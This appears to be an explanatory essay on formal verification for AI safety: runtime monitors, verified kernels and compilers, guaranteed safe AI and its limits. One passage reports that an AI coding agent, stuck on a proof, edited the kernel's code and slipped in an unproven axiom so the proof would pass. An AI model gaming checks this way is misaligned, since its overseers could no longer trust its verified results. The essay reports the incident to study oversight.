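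Checking a system's answers only works when there is a quick test for them. There is one for the factors of a number, but not for whether a piece of medical advice will turn out to be good. A correct answer also doesn't show that the next one will be correct, so someone has to check every answer.

### What a monitor can enforce

A *monitor* is a program that watches another program as it runs and stops it before it takes a forbidden action. The monitor only has to recognise such an action when the program attempts it, so, like the clamp, it doesn't need to predict anything.

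The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor able only to watch and stop a run can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a requirement that is violated at a definite moment, if at all, and nothing the system does afterward can repair the violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happen, so no finite run can violate it.

| Requirement | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the run? | Reason |
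|---|---|---|
| The heater never goes above 1,300 watts | Yes | The monitor sees each setting before the heater receives it |
| The agent eventually answers every request | No | However long it has been silent, it might still answer |
| The agent answers every request within ten seconds | No, it can only report a failure | The violation has a definite moment, but stopping the run doesn't produce an answer |
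| The agent's messages reveal nothing about a secret | No | One run doesn't show whether the messages would have been different with another secret |

A monitor can enforce a rule only if each violation happens at a definite moment and the monitor can anticipate and prevent it. For example, an email may do harm a week after an agent sends it, when stopping the agent no longer helps.

Designers can work around some of these limits. A monitor that can also replace actions, as the clamp does, can send a standard reply after nine seconds. A monitor can protect a secret by blocking all messages once the agent has read it. This rule is stricter than the one we wanted, so it also blocks many harmless messages.

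Stopping can be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car is on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose a trustworthy backup system that can take over from the main controller and bring the car to a safe state.

### Verified kernels and compilers

The *kernel* is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory. An error there can do almost any kind of damage, so researchers have worked hard to prove kernels correct. A *compiler*, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, is another natural target for proof, because an error in it can produce faulty instructions from a correct program.

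The table compares two kernels, seL4 and xv6, with CompCert, a C compiler. The seL4 figures come from Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel. The CompCert figures come from *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), and the xv6 figures come from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026).

| | seL4 | CompCert | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
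| What people proved | The C code does only what its specification allows | The compiled program behaves as the C program requires | The kernel always keeps its invariants, and the console shows only permitted output |
| Verified code | 7,500 lines | About 12,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 100,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 25 person-years, including design | 6 person-years | 102 days, with AI agents |

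In 2009, the seL4 team completed its main proof, which shows that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it finishes. The proof includes about 80 invariants. The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind, so the kernel mostly ignores interrupts while it works, and the original proof covers only one processor. *seL4*, the project's research paper, warns that the proof doesn't make the kernel secure for all purposes, because "secure" would first need a formal definition that depends on how people use the kernel.

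The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, it found small defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out, such as the code that starts the kernel. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the CompCert project quotes, reports a similar pattern for the CompCert compiler. About six processor-years of tests found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler they covered.

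According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak also ignores timing, so the time an operation takes might still leak information to a program. On some processors, the team doesn't have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool checks that the compiled code matches the C code. CompCert's developers instead verified their compiler once, for every program it translates.

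### Guarantees about programs that nobody has checked

A verified kernel can also provide guarantees about other programs without anyone analyzing them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem covers an unknown program that a user runs in xv6's restricted mode. The kernel limits what the program can do, as the clamp does for the heater. The program may print anything on the console, but it can't damage the kernel or change any file that it wasn't given access to.

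The theorem has the same gap as the heater's proof. It guarantees that if a user types "echo hello world", the only output, apart from listed error messages, is "hello world". A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem. The researchers proved safety properties but not liveness properties, so they ran the kernel to confirm that it does print something.

Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of the proof. Once, when an agent could not prove a claim about how the kernel allocates files, it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work. Another time it added the missing claim as an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. An automatic report of every axiom the theorem used exposed the second attempt. The claim was unprovable because the kernel had a bug, one of 11 that the project found. To catch this, people had to read the theorem and its list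 of assumptions, but not the 1.6 million lines of proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with this kind of guarantee. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the model.

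Some researchers argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call this approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". They distinguish AGI turning out to be safe from people being highly confident that it is, and their claim concerns the second. They also propose that even an AI system nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, which applies the idea of proof-carrying code to actions.

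In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers the objection from the halting problem much as Melo and colleagues do, by pointing out that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. The verified kernels are evidence that this is possible. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can specify what to prove, describe the conditions under which it must hold, and complete the proof with a practical amount of work.

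### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could choose a *proxy*, something easier to measure that usually correlates with harm. But a capable system optimizing for the proxy may find harmful ways to score well.

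Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports a conjecture that formal specifications of many tasks would exceed a million lines. *The Specification Trap* (2025) summarises a result by Yao that, for some open-ended tasks, no finite description of forbidden behaviour can match what people intend, and adds that a capable enough system will always find where the two differ.

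But a specification can be useful without matching what people intend, because it can forbid more than necessary, as the heater's range does. A list of permitted actions can be incomplete and still contain only safe ones. The last claim in that summary therefore doesn't follow for a system restricted to such a list. The restriction makes the system less useful, and for a general assistant the loss could be very large.

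Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that verification quickly gets harder, even when the whole world consists of software. A programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder even to state that the program's ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet.

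The main obstacle here is vagueness rather than undecidability. Yao's result uses the halting problem, but people would still disagree about what counts as harm even if every machine had a small memory and every question had a quick answer. Neither chaos nor irreducibility is involved. Young proposes verifiable physical limits that hold whatever a system's software does. A fuse that cuts off the heater above 1,300 watts is a simple example, and installing it doesn't require a definition of harm.

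### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but didn't prove it would land. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of such missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

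Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker of *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

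A commenter calls Dickson's objection unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much easier goal, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list, without simulating anything. But they also propose checking whether a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a fixed limit, and the objection does apply to that. The easier guarantee is worth having, but it doesn't cover unlisted pathogens.

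Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that chaos makes an accurate world model impossible. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI system could carry out complicated dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model, and that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world. The first reply is sound, but the resulting guarantee may be weak. In their example, a model has at most a small probability of being wrong at each step. If that probability is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability that the model stays right for 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

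The second reply is less convincing. An AI system can correct its plan as it goes and needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. The system may also have a model of the world that nobody else can read.

The proposal for modelling people avoids prediction by listing the things a person might do and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe for every one of them. The heater's proof treats rule 30 in the same way. But if people might do almost anything, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action.

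Chaos makes detailed long-range models useless, but it doesn't prevent proofs that a system stays within set boundaries. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest renewing a guarantee at short intervals instead of seeking a permanent one. Irreducibility matters if the only way to find out what a virus does is to simulate it step by step. For most of Dickson's examples, the more immediate problem is that nobody knows the rules or the starting state well enough.

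Dickson also asks how a customer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing fault or a secret modification. He concludes that proofs about physical machines will need thorough and continuous inspection of the machines, which AI companies may not accept.

### The cost of proof

Proving things about software seems to take less effort than it used to. Verifying seL4 took years, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to build their framework and verify a kernel of similar size that was not designed for verification. The comparison isn't exact, because the seL4 figure includes designing the kernel and the proofs establish different things. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also planned the proof themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

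Progress has been uneven. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), published six months earlier, gives an example from seL4 in which two reasoning models recognised the problem but couldn't correctly apply a standard proof command. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but expected much less help with models and specifications. The xv6 project fits this view because it used an existing processor model and relied on people to state the theorem. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a way to automate part of the specification by working out from a software library's code and documentation how other programs are allowed to use it.

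Undecidability means that nobody can set a time limit that is long enough for every proof search. Irreducibility makes a proof take more computation only when the property depends on details that must be computed step by step. Proving that the heater will be at exactly 900 watts in minute one million would probably mean running rule 30, but proving that it will be in the range takes three lines.

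Intractability is a more direct concern. Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) considers a system that checks its own output against rules whose words have several possible meanings. Even deciding whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the rules is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve many other problems that researchers think have no fast method. Young infers that a system that responds quickly to complex rules can't be checking them completely. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and a quick response to an easy case could still include a complete check.

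Proofs about neural networks are far behind proofs about ordinary software. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes what the speaker calls a toy example, in which researchers extracted the method a small network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as a short program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares two ways of approving changes that an AI system makes to itself. A classifier judges whether each change looks safe, while a verifier approves only changes it can prove safe. As more changes are proposed, the number of good changes the verifier can approve grows in proportion, but the number the classifier can approve grows more and more slowly if it may let through only a fixed total of unsafe changes.

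The same paper tests a verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The verifier checked changes that could adjust 147,456 numbers, and approved about 35% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones. That guarantee relies on an estimate of how quickly the network's behaviour can change. Without the estimate, the verifier could handle changes to at most 17,408 numbers. The Qwen3 model that gave 80 different answers to one prompt has about 1,900 times as many weights as GPT-2.
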